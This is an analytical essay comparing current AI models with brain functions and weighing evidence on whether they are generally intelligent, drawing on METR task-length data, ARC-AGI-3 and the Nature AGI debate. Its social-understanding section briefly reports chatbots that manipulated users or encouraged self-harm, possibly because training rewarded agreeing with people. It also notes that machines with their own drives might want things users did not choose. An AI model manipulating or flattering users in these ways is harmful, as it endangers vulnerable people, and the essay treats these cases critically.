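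Nearly all of the benchmarks were in the middle tier. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, in which the model must work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles, and τ²-bench, in which it must cooperate with customers who need help. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it still reported several tests of top-tier functions. Developers have since stopped testing most of these functions separately, presumably because they assume that new models have them.

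The survey's method was biased toward finding tests of the rarely explored functions, since it counted any benchmark that involved at least one of them. The shortage of such tests is therefore probably real, at least in what the companies published, though they may run others privately. Models may also have abilities that weren't tested, so the survey is better evidence of developers' priorities than of what their models can do.

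### How success falls as tasks get longer

The most detailed evidence for a missing function comes from METR, an organisation that measures how AI agents perform on long tasks. METR defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% length is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% length is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security.

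Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work. If it completes half of all 16-hour tasks, it will complete a quarter of 32-hour tasks, because it has to survive the same risk twice. To find its 80% length, we need the fraction x of 16 hours for which

0.5^x = 0.8, so x = log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The 80% length is then about 5 hours, and the ratio between the two lengths is 0.32 whatever the agent's 50% length.

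Mineault and colleagues calculated this ratio for leading models. It was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as expected if the failure rate is constant. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, it has stayed near 0.2, even though the 50% length grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. For people, the researchers' estimate is only 0.04.

A lower ratio means that success falls more gently as tasks get longer. One can describe this with a standard formula from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people live or machines last:

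chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ 50% length)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the agent gets further when k is below 1. Mineault and colleagues put k at about 0.68 for recent models and 0.36 for people. The table applies these values to three imaginary workers who all have a 50% length of 16 hours.

| Failure pattern | 80% length | Success on a 1.6-hour task | Success on a 160-hour task |
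|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (k = 1) | 5 hours | 93% | 0.1% |
| Recent models (k = 0.68) | 3 hours | 87% | 4% |
| People (k = 0.36) | 40 minutes | 74% | 20% |

So the human pattern is much better for a month-long project and worse for a short job. The philosopher Ord makes the same point in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, and says that neither pattern is clearly better overall. Ord had proposed the constant failure rate, but gave it up in February 2026 after seeing Hamilton's (2026) reanalysis of METR's data, in which k was below 1 for every model.

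Mineault and colleagues think people do better on long tasks because they notice when something is going wrong and change their approach. If they are right, newer models make fewer mistakes at each step but are no better than GPT-4 at recovering from them, and the function these models lack is metacognition. The researchers suspect that the additional training developers introduced with GPT-4 gave models some metacognition, which would explain the earlier drop in the ratio from 0.3 to 0.2.

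The researchers illustrate the problem with a chess program. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to write a web page for practising three endgames in which White can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board and pieces, but often included impossible positions, such as one where Black was already in check on White's turn. When the researchers pointed out the mistakes to Claude's coding agent, it kept trying to come up with positions itself instead of checking them with a chess library it had already loaded. The researchers acknowledge that newer models may well pass this particular test.

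### Does the ratio show a lack of metacognition?

The human ratio is the weakest number in the argument. Mineault and colleagues worked it out from two other points on the curve, a success rate of 50% on tasks of about 90 minutes and 20% on tasks of 16 hours. Taken literally, it gives a human 80% length of

90 minutes × 0.04 ≈ 4 minutes

Professional programmers fail a fifth of four-minute tasks, probably for reasons other than inability. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced METR's method, warns that the human success rates are "artificially low". METR's pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they expected to earn more. Others seem to have lacked the right expertise or become bored. Such failures can make the human curve look flat even if people are no better than machines at recovering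 from errors.

The models' ratio is also uncertain. In January, METR (2026) cautioned that its 50% and 80% lengths are not independent estimates, because one simple curve produces both. In March, METR (2026) fitted other reasonable curves to the same results, which for recent models lowered the 50% length by up to 35% and raised the 80% length by up to 100%. A few failures on very easy tasks can also change both lengths substantially. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% length fell from 12 hours to 9 and its 80% length nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. That raises the ratio from roughly 0.1 to more than 0.2.

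Errors in the task lengths matter too. METR's own estimates of how long people take are often wrong by a factor of three or four, which makes success appear to fall more gently than it really does. METR suggests, very tentatively, that correcting for this would lower the best models' 50% lengths by about 30% and raise their 80% lengths by about 20%:

0.2 × 1.2 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 0.34

That is almost exactly the ratio for a constant failure rate. The correction is much too uncertain to show that the rate is constant, but it could remove the whole improvement that Mineault and colleagues attribute to better training. They can point out that correcting every model might still leave the ratio unchanged since GPT-4. METR found that using the same slope for all models predicted new results best. This fits Mineault and colleagues' claim that the shape of the curve has not changed much, though it may also mean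 that there are too few data to measure each model's slope.

The gentle decline could also come from differences between tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, near the length at which GPT-5 succeeds half the time, the model always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. An agent that could do half the tasks of every length and none of the others would have a 50% success rate on short and long tasks alike. That would look like perfect recovery from mistakes, even if the agent never corrected one. People's results could have a similar cause. A programmer who knows the relevant tools will probably finish both a short task and a long one, while someone who doesn't will fail both.

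Hamilton adds that longer tasks also tend to be harder, so the data cannot separate endurance from difficulty. He found that the survival formula was the better fit for seven models and METR's usual curve for seven others. The two agree in the middle but can differ enormously at the extremes, where recovery from mistakes should matter most. Of METR's 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable (METR, 2026).

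Finally, models improved at recovering from mistakes without any clear change in the ratio. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in more than a third of 31 failed attempts. For o1, a later OpenAI model, this happened in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too soon, which included handing in work without checking it. Both are failures of self-monitoring, but the ratio can't be used to tell them apart.

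### Metacognition

The direct evidence about metacognition is more useful than the ratio. In people, the prefrontal cortex helps track how confident they are in a decision and adjust what they do. For example, a traveller who keeps passing the same church can check a map.

Amiri Golilarz, Penchala and Rahimi (2025), in *Bridging the Gap*, argue that current networks have no internal way to detect their own errors or the limits of their knowledge. They offer no experiments, and the claim is too strong. In one of METR's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put some code in the wrong place, failed several times to repair the file, and then rewrote it from scratch. To do this, it had to detect that the repairs were failing and choose another approach, even if it took longer than a good programmer would have.

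Developers also add self-checking from outside the model. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists "reflection steps" among the standard parts of an agent. After some work, the surrounding program prompts the model to review what it has done, then includes the review in the model's next input. An agent can also run tests on its code. These checks perform some of the functions of metacognition, but they work best when there is something to check against. METR found that agents did badly without clear feedback, for example when they had to guess a hidden function from only a few probes.

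Models seem to be better at reacting to an error than at recognizing in advance what they don't know. In another METR task, agents had to use an unfamiliar programming interface, and a file explained how it worked. They typically guessed the commands first and read the file only after getting an error. Mineault and colleagues cite several studies in which models overestimated their abilities, although people often do the same.

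They also say models are slow to abandon a strategy when the rules change. Psychologists test this with the Stroop task, in which a person sees the word "red" in blue ink and must name the ink color instead of reading the word. Rats and monkeys can learn versions of the task that require them to follow whichever rule currently applies, so this is one function on which models could be compared with rats. The chess example points to a similar weakness in models. But the agent tests date from 2025 or earlier, and models now finish far longer software tasks, so those tests probably overstate the present gap.

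### Learning after training

A brain changes as it learns. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Bridging Minds and Machines* that the brain first holds new information in working memory, and that lasting memories gradually move to networks in the cortex. Mineault and colleagues note that a teenager can learn to drive in about a dozen hours. Learning to drive doesn't make the teenager forget how to swim.

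Using a language model does not change its parameters, and training it further on new material can make it lose skills it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. This happens because many skills share the same parameters, so adjusting them to reduce the error on new examples can increase it on old ones. Developers can mix old examples in with the new or train another model from scratch, but both take a lot of computing compared with a person's afternoon of practice.

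A model can still learn temporarily from its context, the text and images it is given. In the video game study described earlier, the best language model worked out unfamiliar games as it played and did nearly as well as people. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (Gwern, 2024) cites an experiment in which models learned to translate a language they didn't know from a single grammar book. These examples suggest that current models can learn quickly from little material, but what they learn is lost when the context is cleared unless someone saves it.

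Agents therefore keep notes. After finishing a job, an agent might write that a certain test fails unless the database is running, and read the note before the next job. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) describes agents that improve from their own experience this way, and reports that researchers have started to build benchmarks for it. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but much less well for skills that are hard to put into words. Reading "lean into the turn" doesn't teach anyone to ride a bicycle, and an agent that has read its notes may still need to reason slowly through something that practice would have made automatic.

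If the developer counts as part of the system, the system can learn from experience, because a company can train its next model on what happened to the last one and pass the result to millions of copies at once. But this learning happens in large, occasional steps, and people decide what goes into the training data, whereas a bee can learn about a new patch of flowers as soon as it finds it.

### Memory of events

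Episodic memory, the memory of events, lets a person distinguish where they parked this morning from where they parked yesterday. The hippocampus links what happened, where and when, usually after a single experience. The person can later recall the event from a partial cue, such as the smell of the car park.

A computer can store every word of a conversation and every command an agent ran, with exact times, which no person could do, but deciding which of these records matter months later is harder. Amiri Golilarz, Al Khatib and Rahimi (2025), in *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence*, contrast the brain's lasting memories with the limited context that language models depend on. Agents get around this limit by searching stored records and copying the relevant ones into the context. The search may miss a record worded differently from the query, or return an old plan without the later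 message that cancelled it. Mao and colleagues say that AI memory does not forget selectively, rehearse old material on its own, or adapt what it has stored to new situations.

METR's results suggest that memory within a task is already quite good. METR describes a typical task of several hours as repairing a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A model that completes half of METR's 16-hour tasks must keep track of much of what it has tried, either in its context or in notes. The tests don't cover whether the model would remember the job six months later and recognise a similar fault in another system, as an experienced engineer often does.

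On this evidence, memory of events fits better in the middle tier. Current systems mainly lack the link between memory and learning. The hippocampus also helps the cortex turn many separate episodes into general knowledge, but retrieving an old record does not change the model's parameters.

### Social understanding

Living with other people requires some idea of what they know, want and feel. Psychologists call this theory of mind, and often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one such story, Anna puts her chocolate in a drawer and leaves, and her brother moves it to a cupboard. Children from about age four can say that Anna will look in the drawer.

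Some results here are better than the bottom tier would suggest. Mao and colleagues describe a comparison with 1,907 people in which GPT-4 did as well or better on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but was weaker at recognising a faux pas, such as criticising a vase to the person who gave it. GPT-4 is now an old model, and in the 2026 study of six models described earlier, average accuracy on short social reasoning tasks was nearly as high as on language.

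Mao and colleagues object that these tests measure only behaviour, and that a model could imitate social reasoning without having any. The tests are limited even as measures of performance, because brief written stories cover a narrow range of situations. The stories also set out the relevant facts, whereas at a real dinner one has to notice that a guest has gone quiet. METR's long tasks involve no cooperation with other agents.

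Understanding a feeling is also different from responding well to it. Mineault and colleagues point to chatbots that have manipulated users or encouraged them to harm themselves. A chatbot might do this because it failed to recognise distress, or because its training rewarded it for agreeing with people. The second would be a failure of its goals. Harmful behaviour alone doesn't show that a chatbot lacks social understanding, because a capable con man understands people very well and still harms them.

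### Hunger, curiosity and other drives

The hypothalamus drives hunger, which changes the risks an animal will take. A hungry rat will cross an open space that it avoids when full. Curiosity also comes from within, since rats and people explore without being offered a reward.

AI systems get their goals from training and from the people who use them. Developers choose a reinforcement learning program's reward, which doesn't normally rise and fall with the program's needs as hunger does. Researchers have experimented with rewarding programs for finding something new, but RealKM's reprint of the chapter calls this work rudimentary. SCAMPER, the simulated rat described earlier, found distant treats only when it had a component that made it wander, so even a simple substitute for curiosity can help.

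Amiri Golilarz and colleagues say that current systems never act without instructions and have no motivation to seek out missing information. This was already an exaggeration in 2025, when agents could choose their own intermediate steps and search for what they needed. But the METR agents that didn't read the instructions behaved much as if they had little curiosity. Telling agents to read the documentation first might fix this, but they would then be following the user's instruction rather than seeking the information on their own initiative.

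Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, and Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist, think drives do much more than make an animal eat or explore. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex and starts with very little knowledge, and a steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and is largely inborn. The steering part directs what the learning part learns. This resembles Beren's account of the brain.

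For example, a newborn has a crude, inborn tendency to look at anything with roughly the layout of a face. This gives many faces to the cortex, which soon becomes far better at recognising them than the inborn detector. Other inborn circuits can then attach rewards to what the cortex has learned, such as a mother's smile. Similarly, someone born with a simple fear of small scuttling things may come to shiver at the word "spider", even though evolution could not have built in a response to that word.

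Marblestone suggests that AI researchers have concentrated on network designs and learning methods and paid too little attention to the objectives the brain uses to train itself. A language model starts with one main objective, predicting the next word. The brain may have evolved many objectives that take effect at different ages, which might help explain how children learn so much from so little. If so, a better learning method alone would not let a machine learn as much from as little, because the machine would still lack the signals that direct a child's learning.

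Gwern doubts that children choose very informative examples, though he was writing about children's learning in general and not replying to either of them. In theory, a learner that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. But children will watch the same video hundreds of times, and they explore a new game more or less at random, whereas a methodical adult would learn it faster. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit because he liked the sound.

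This is a reasonable objection to the idea that curiosity makes children efficient, but a weaker one to Byrnes and Marblestone, because a drive can direct learning without directing it efficiently. A child who loves funny noises will behave just as Gwern did. Inborn drives also have effects that nobody would notice in a child's choice of games, such as making faces and voices interesting in the first months of life.

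The success of language models is a more serious problem for Byrnes and Marblestone. These models learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning with no inborn interest in any of it. Byrnes and Marblestone could answer that the models benefit indirectly from human drives, because the training text reflects what people care about. Drives would then matter less for learning what people write about at length, and more for learning what they seldom write down, such as how to handle objects or calm a frightened child. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving a large network drives like a child's and comparing how fast it learns with and without them.

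### Which gaps matter?

A machine that did everything a brain does would have to control a heartbeat. Few people who make claims about AI mean to include that, and even a robot only needs to manage its own battery and temperature, which is much simpler. According to RealKM's reprint, copying every human function is not necessarily the goal, and making machines useful and safe matters more.

A fairer test is whether the lack of a function stops a system from doing something else people expect of it. An AI office assistant can do its job without hunger, but a robot that works alone for weeks would need something to make it look for a charging point before its battery ran out. Byrnes thinks a brain-like machine could do without hunger but would probably need something like curiosity.

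Lifelong learning easily passes the test. A new employee who had to reread a file of notes every morning could be very useful, but would find it hard to develop the judgement that comes from years in a job. Lifelong learning also matters when comparing AI systems with animals, since even a worm learns from a bad experience. Good notes and frequent retraining may make up for much of this lack in office work, but they seem less likely to do so for a robot that has to adjust to a worn joint or an unfamiliar kitchen.

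Metacognition matters most where mistakes have serious consequences. METR notes that some jobs are not worth handing to a machine unless it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and it is unknown how long a task models can complete that reliably. Mineault and colleagues add that it is difficult to work with a system whose mistakes nobody can predict. A colleague who admits to being unsure is easier to rely on than one who is right slightly more often but never gives a warning.

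Some of the missing functions, such as having drives of its own, may be better left out of an AI system. A machine with its own drives might explore and learn better, but it would also want things its users did not choose. The chapter in RealKM treats such motivation as potentially dangerous for this reason. Byrnes argues that a brain-like machine's inborn drives would largely determine what it wants, so developers should work out which drives are safe before building such a machine.

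## Does success on a wide range of tasks amount to generality?

Success on many tasks is good evidence of generality, but those tasks may draw on only a few functions. By late 2026 the leading language models could help prove famous theorems, finish software projects and work out the rules of unfamiliar games, which makes them general by most definitions that count tasks. They look less general under definitions that count functions, mainly because they still don't keep what they learn from experience.

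### The case that AI is already general

The best-known statement of this view is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, February 2026), in which Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that language models already have artificial general intelligence (AGI). They start from a common informal definition of AGI as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can do.

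According to Erika Johnson, who described the work for the University of California, this definition doesn't require perfection, because experts make mistakes even in their own fields. It doesn't require one system to do everything, since no person can. A machine also doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass people. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and a person can't do anything similar, but nobody concludes that human intelligence isn't general.

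Chen and colleagues then sorted the evidence into three levels. At the conversational level, a system can read, write and chat. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. At the expert level, a system wins olympiad gold medals, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and copes with practical and creative work. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues thought that the leading models had reached the expert level.

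The comment's best point is that it is unfair to judge a model differently from a person just because it is a machine. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the comment's claim that we judge other people by "behaviour, conversation and problem-solving". If a stranger who communicated only by text solved olympiad problems, repaired a program, explained a contract and wrote a passable sonnet, we would call her intelligent without asking to examine her brain.

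Chen and colleagues consider several possible reasons to deny that models have general intelligence. Models make up facts, but people have false memories. Models act only when given a task, but the Oracle of Delphi also spoke only when asked a question. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking did physics almost entirely through text and a synthesised voice. The comparison with Hawking is weaker than it looks, because he lost his movement as an adult, after he had learned about the world with a working body. His case shows that a person can keep a general intelligence without moving much, but not that a person can acquire one that way.

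### What AI had done by December 2026

The case is stronger now than when Chen and colleagues made it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Prime numbers become rarer as one counts upwards, but irregularly. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, tightly limits how much the number of primes up to any given point can differ from a standard estimate.

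Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day using several checking programs. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

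The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was joint work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. This is good evidence that a model can supply an important idea at the limits of mathematics and weaker evidence that it could have directed the search alone, though very few mathematicians could have done either.

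In software, Claude Mythos can complete about half of METR's 16-hour tasks. In medicine, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases where both could ask questions and order tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%. A generalist would normally send such a patient to a specialist, so the gap probably overstates the system's advantage in an ordinary clinic.

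MAI-DxO is a system for medical diagnosis, so its success adds to what AI systems can do collectively but doesn't make any one of them more general. Claude is better evidence of generality because the same family of models writes software, proves theorems and answers everyday questions.

Results from ordinary work are less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, where she works. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. One reason may be that a computer can easily check a proof but not a report.

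### What "rodent-level" can still describe

Current AI systems can prove theorems, write programs and diagnose diseases, which no rodent can do. "Rodent-level" therefore can't describe their overall ability, even if everything LeCun says about the physical world is right.

The phrase assumes that abilities lie on one scale, with rats somewhere below people. A machine and a rat could be clearly ranked if one did everything at least as well as the other. But Claude is better than a rat at algebra and worse at crossing a cluttered cellar in the dark. Ranking them overall would require deciding how much each ability counts, and there is no natural way to decide that.

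"Rodent-level" still makes sense for a particular function. For example, one can test whether a robot is below rodent level at finding its way around an unfamiliar building by putting the robot and a rat in the building. The term also describes a useful target for engineers, since a machine that could do everything a rat does would have several functions that no current system combines. But it doesn't help an employer predict what a language model will do in an office.

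### Replies to the comment in Nature

Nature published at least two replies to Chen and colleagues, including one by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. The longer version of their reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible competence in many environments, including new ones. They argue that success on benchmarks can't establish this competence because developers can train their models on similar questions. They cite medical research in which models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, which suggests that the models were relying on something other than the intended evidence. Small changes to the questions made the models unreliable.

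They also argue that the same behaviour can have different causes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen before. Few would conclude that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, people and language models often agreed when rating the reliability of news sources, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

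The experiment on news sources is the best of these examples, because a confident answer based on poor evidence is worse however the model arrived at it. Other parts of the reply have become less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues said that models struggle with long chains of reasoning. They also played down AI's solutions to open mathematical problems, partly because some of those problems were obscure, but that objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Finally, they cited an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but companies can be slow to adopt even a very general technology.

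Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating both people and language models as black boxes. He argues that we know how language models work, since engineers built them to predict the next piece of text, and that this mechanism explains their behaviour without supposing that they are intelligent. We have no such alternative explanation for intelligent behaviour in people, because we don't fully understand how human thought works.

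Knowing that a model predicts text explains rather little, however. It doesn't tell us why the text is a valid proof. Leon Bergen, one of the comment's four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci would accept a claim of AGI only if the known mechanism could not fully account for a system's behaviour, and it is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition. People would still be intelligent if neuroscientists traced every human thought to cells and synapses. Vannacci could reply that human intelligence needn't meet this condition because our concept of intelligence comes from it. That would exempt people from his test, but machines still couldn't pass it.

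The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, attacks the inference from behaviour more directly. Imagine an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. It would pass any test that someone could give by keyboard, but it would have no intelligence at all. The table would also be impossibly large. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 100-word messages is

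10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰

and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table, and says that this is beside the point because he is making a claim about what "intelligence" means. He is right that behaviour and intelligence are different concepts. But behaviour can still be strong evidence of intelligence if the only unintelligent way to produce it is impossible in practice. Maudlin answers that language models are themselves unintelligent systems of a practical size, which is the very thing in dispute.

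Neither he nor Vannacci shows that models lack generality. If a system could handle many new kinds of task without understanding any of them, it would still be general.

### Ten abilities and one score

Researchers have tried to replace this argument with a measurement. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists derived this theory from a century of research on mental tests, and it has shaped most modern IQ tests. Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 percentage points to the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

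| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Many of the questions are easy for people. One is what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. In a speed test, you draw as many circles as you can with a mouse in 20 seconds. The list leaves out movement and touch because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mind rather than the body.

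The scores are now old. Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only these two models when it was last archived in August 2026. Current models would probably do better on several rows, but not in mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks. A model that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points as one that reliably does calculus. This cap is sensible in a measure of breadth because it stops exceptional mathematical ability from making up for a poor memory.

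### How the weights change the total

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. Suppose someone interested in academic work gives knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics 20% each, and splits the remaining 40% equally among the other seven abilities. GPT-5 averages 40% on those seven, so its total is

0.2 × (90 + 100 + 100) + 0.4 × 40 = 74%

Someone hiring a long-term assistant might instead give 20% to each of the three kinds of memory. GPT-5 averages 70% on the remaining seven abilities:

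0.2 × (40 + 0 + 40) + 0.4 × 70 = 44%

The choice of abilities affects the score as much as their weights do. Someone who wanted to measure a whole brain might add walking, grasping, balance, touch and smell. GPT-5 would presumably score zero on all five, and with all 15 abilities weighted equally, its overall score would fall from 57% to 38% (570 ÷ 15).

So the same model, with the same abilities, can be rated three-quarters of the way to AGI or little more than a third. The comparison between models is much more reliable. GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability in the table, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

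Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding the scores because a high score in one ability can hide a complete failure in another. He tries the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. On slightly different figures, GPT-5 has an ordinary average of 58% but a geometric mean of 16%. Averaging the results of a range of such formulas, from lenient to strict, gives 24%.

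A geometric mean is zero if any of its values is zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing GPT-5's zero for memory storage with one millionth, but the result depends heavily on that number. Using one hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's overall score from 16% to 39%. The method would also give a person with perfect scores in nine abilities and total amnesia only 25%, though most of us would say that such a person had a general intelligence and a serious disability.

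Fourati's broader point still holds despite these problems. If some jobs need all ten abilities together, improving a model's weakest ability helps more than improving its strongest. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same point, and recommend publishing a model's score on each ability instead of relying on the total. They also warn that one ability can make it hard to notice that another is missing. For instance, a model that rereads a long record of past work may seem to remember it.

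Google DeepMind proposed a different list in March 2026 in *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026). According to Enterprise DNA, it has eight basic faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two faculties, problem-solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. The list has separate entries for learning and metacognition but not for mathematics, so it gives more prominence to functions that current models perform badly.

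DeepMind also proposes comparing AI systems with a range of people. According to Endigest's summary, researchers would give a system and a representative sample of people the same broad set of tasks, then find where the system falls among them. For example, a system might do better than 95% of people at reasoning but only 10% at learning. This seems more informative than a single pass mark, but someone has to write good tests first. DeepMind announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for writing them.

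### Learning unfamiliar games

Testing a system against a list of human abilities can show how broad it is, but not whether it could learn something new. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can produce with enough training data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes this argument as a challenge to the usual practice of inferring general intelligence from a collection of benchmarks. LeCun similarly defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems that one was not trained to solve.

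Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, released a test of this, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of simple on-screen games with no instructions. The player has to work out the goal and the rules by trying things, and then plan how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player that tries everything at random scores badly even if it eventually wins.

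Every leading model scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model understood the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole.

Later the same year GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model turned each game into a compact set of rules, using a shorthand it had made up to record its plans and the positions of objects. At its highest effort setting, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the typical successful player among the roughly 500 members of the public ARC Prize had tested, and about half as many on average. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra,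 scored 100%.

These scores depend on how the test lets a model retain information. In ARC Prize's standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's own setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

| GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort | Score |
|---|---|
| Standard setup, notes only | 62.7% |
| OpenAI's setup, with earlier reasoning preserved | 98.6% |

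The model did worse in the standard setup, where it had to decide what to write down, whereas the human players managed with their own memories. Most of what the model lost there was therefore not due to an inability to understand the games. ARC Prize thinks a true AGI should succeed with notes alone.

The early and late scores may not be strictly comparable, because ARC Prize also relaxed the human standard. According to *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize originally compared each model with the second-best person on a level, which rewarded luck, and now uses more typical play. That change could hardly account for a rise from below 1% to near 100%.

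This is the best evidence that language models have some intelligence, if intelligence means handling problems that one's training did not cover. However, OpenAI may have trained its model on many similar games. ARC Prize does not call the model AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks that a true AGI would have to solve ARC-AGI-3 because ordinary people can. Even if so, solving it would not prove that a system is an AGI.

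Success on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is easy to mistake for generality. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The contestants built their programs to solve these particular puzzles, so a high score doesn't mean that a program can do anything else.

### Are people uneven too?

The most common objection to calling models general is that they do very well on some tasks but fail at others that people find easy. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that pass tests of social understanding but fail when the wording changes slightly. Some also give good advice in text but fail to follow it when they act as agents.

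People's abilities are uneven too. A professor of Greek may be unable to change a tyre. Chen and colleagues would add that if nobody has every human ability, it is unfair to demand them all of a machine. Human performance also looks even partly because people wrote the tests. Everyone would score very low on parts of a test that included reading a thousand pages in a minute and translating among fifty languages.

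The reply is fair, but unevenness in people differs from unevenness in models. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which Fourati mentions as one of the best-established findings about intelligence. An employer can therefore learn something about an applicant's judgement from her mathematics degree. We may learn much less from a model's success in mathematics about whether it will notice that a customer's order makes no sense. So when Chen and colleagues say that we credit people with general intelligence on weaker evidence, a critic can answer that we can infer more about a person from the same evidence.

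Models' abilities are related, however. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which models trained with more computing power did better on a variety of tests. Success in one area is therefore some evidence of success in another, but this correlation can't be used to detect an ability that all the models lack, such as lasting memory.

A person can also overcome a weakness by learning. The professor could learn to change a tyre in an afternoon and still know how next year, whereas a language model would have to read the instructions again. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares this limitation to Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder in which people lose the ability to form new memories. He doesn't think such deficits would rule out general intelligence. That seems right about people, though someone who develops amnesia at fifty can draw on decades of earlier experience, and would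 still need help to hold most jobs.

### How much does the training data explain?

Sceptics also point out that models need far more examples than people do. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) suggests that people form compact, abstract ideas, whereas language models mostly store and reuse a huge number of special cases. If so, the models seem general because human writing covers so much, and they should do badly on tasks it doesn't cover.

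Chen and colleagues reply that how someone learned a skill doesn't affect how good they are at it. A chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who reached it in a year. This is true of chess, but generality includes the ability to learn new skills. If both masters now had to learn Go, most people would expect the faster learner to do better.

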